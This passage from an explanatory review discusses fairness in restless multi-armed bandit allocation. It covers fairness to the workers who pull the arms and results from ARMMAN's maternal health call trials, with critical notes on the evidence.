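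The algorithm was tested on a Philippine survey of family incomes and on COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores from the US criminal justice system. In both cases the disadvantaged group received close to 50% of the selections, in line with its share of the arms. The algorithm lost much less measured reward than one that tossed a coin to pick a group and then chose the best arm in it.

But the unbiased rewards in these datasets are unknown, so the tests can't show that the correction was right. If the groups really differ, the algorithm will remove that difference along with any bias.

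### Fairness to the workers

The people who deliver the service can be treated unfairly too. *Fairness for Workers Who Pull the Arms* (Biswas, Killian and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of rangers who patrol a national park for snares. Sending each ranger wherever she is most effective may require some to walk much farther than others.

Each worker in the model has her own costs, skills and budget. The fairness condition requires the difference in cost between the busiest and least busy workers to stay below a set limit in every round. To achieve this, the workers take turns, and each gets the best remaining task for her according to a version of the Whittle index that accounts for what the other workers might do later. A worker drops out when no remaining task fits within her budget.

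In small simulations, this method earned at most 19% less than the best possible plan without a fairness condition. The largest loss came when some workers were better than others at every task, because sharing the work evenly then means using the weaker workers more. With 50 to 150 tasks, the method met the fairness condition up to 4.7 times as often as a standard planner and lost only about 6% of the reward.

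Fairness to workers can conflict with fairness to patients. If remote patients take longer to visit, a limit on differences in workload could leave them with fewer visits. Biswas and colleagues don't impose a fairness condition on the arms.

### What ARMMAN's call service has reported

The best evidence from real use comes from ARMMAN's programme, which has selected mothers by Whittle ranking since April 2022. Verma and colleagues report in their five-year review that the system has served more than 350,000 mothers. About 90% of the women enrolled live below the international poverty line, so even the relatively well-off mothers who receive calls are usually poor.

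An early pilot, described in *Selective Intervention Planning using Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), called mothers who a model predicted would have low engagement. The later system calls those predicted to gain the most from a call. These can be different women, because a call may not persuade someone who is about to stop listening. In Broome's terms, the programme moved from claims based on need towards expected benefit.

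Mate and colleagues note that in the first field trial, any woman, including those in the group that got no extra calls, could request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. A mother the algorithm doesn't select therefore has another way to get help, if she knows about it.

The next trial compared two ways of training the prediction model. Of 9,000 women, a third got no calls, a third got calls based on a model trained for accurate predictions, and a third got calls based on one trained to produce good allocations. Both groups with calls had 300 a week for six weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of engagement compared with its starting level. Calls based on the accuracy-trained model prevented 181 of these losses, or 10%, and calls based on the allocation-trained model prevented 560, or about 31%. That is roughly ten calls for each week saved with the first model and three with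 the second.

Both groups used the same ranking rule and made the same number of calls. The difference came from which women the predictions ranked highest. That difference is much larger than the gap between SoftFair and the Whittle benchmark in simulation, so better predictions may matter more for a programme like this than the choice between a ranking and a lottery.

The largest trial had 34,453 women and tested whether the calls changed what mothers knew and did. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, assigned half of the women at random to a group that could receive calls and half to a group that could not. In the first group, the algorithm then chose about 35% for a call, with at most one call per woman. (The reported totals don't fit together. About 330 calls a week for 11 weeks would come to around 3,500, but the paper gives a total of about 12,000.)

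To be eligible, a woman had to have answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks. This requirement was meant to avoid wasting calls on dead phone numbers, which is reasonable when calls are so scarce. But it also excludes women who have lost access to a phone for a month, and they may need support more than most. Neither softmax nor any other selection rule can give them a chance of a call, because these rules choose only among eligible women.

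After the births, interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to asked up to 23 questions about health.

| | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron tablets | 23% | 28% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium tablets | 24% | 31% | 0.041 |
| Score on the baby's birth weight | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.008 |

These gains are encouraging, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks from the p-values. With 23 questions, about two would have p-values below 0.1 by chance alone, one in each direction. The survey also reached only about half of the women on its list. It included only women who had answered their calls from the group that could receive them, while the comparison group included women who might not have answered. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on their Whittle indices, but this may not completely remove the difference.

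There is less evidence about who misses out. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) explains that ARMMAN doesn't collect data on caste or religion, so the researchers, with advice from public health experts, tested fairness by education and income instead. Not collecting this data protects the women's privacy, but nobody can then check directly whether mothers of one caste or religion get fewer calls than others.

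*Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) reports field results from Kilkari, the other Indian message programme. It compares areas of Odisha, a state in eastern India, after two campaigns in June 2023. Listening rose by 16% among women whom community health workers visited and by 5% among those who answered an automated reminder. The study did not test bandit selection. Women confirmed a visit by ringing a number, and only 148 calls came in, so the visited group may have been unusually keen.

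None of these field studies selected women by softmax. In the ARMMAN trials, the only lottery assigned women to groups, and within the groups that used the algorithm, the calls went to the women with the highest indices. The results for SoftFair, outcome-fair charging and fairness to workers all come from simulations. Jain and colleagues point out that real programmes have used lotteries for other scarce goods, including school places and COVID-19 treatments. But the field trials of restless bandits can't show how much benefit would be lost by using a softmax lottery, or whether the mothers would consider it fair.
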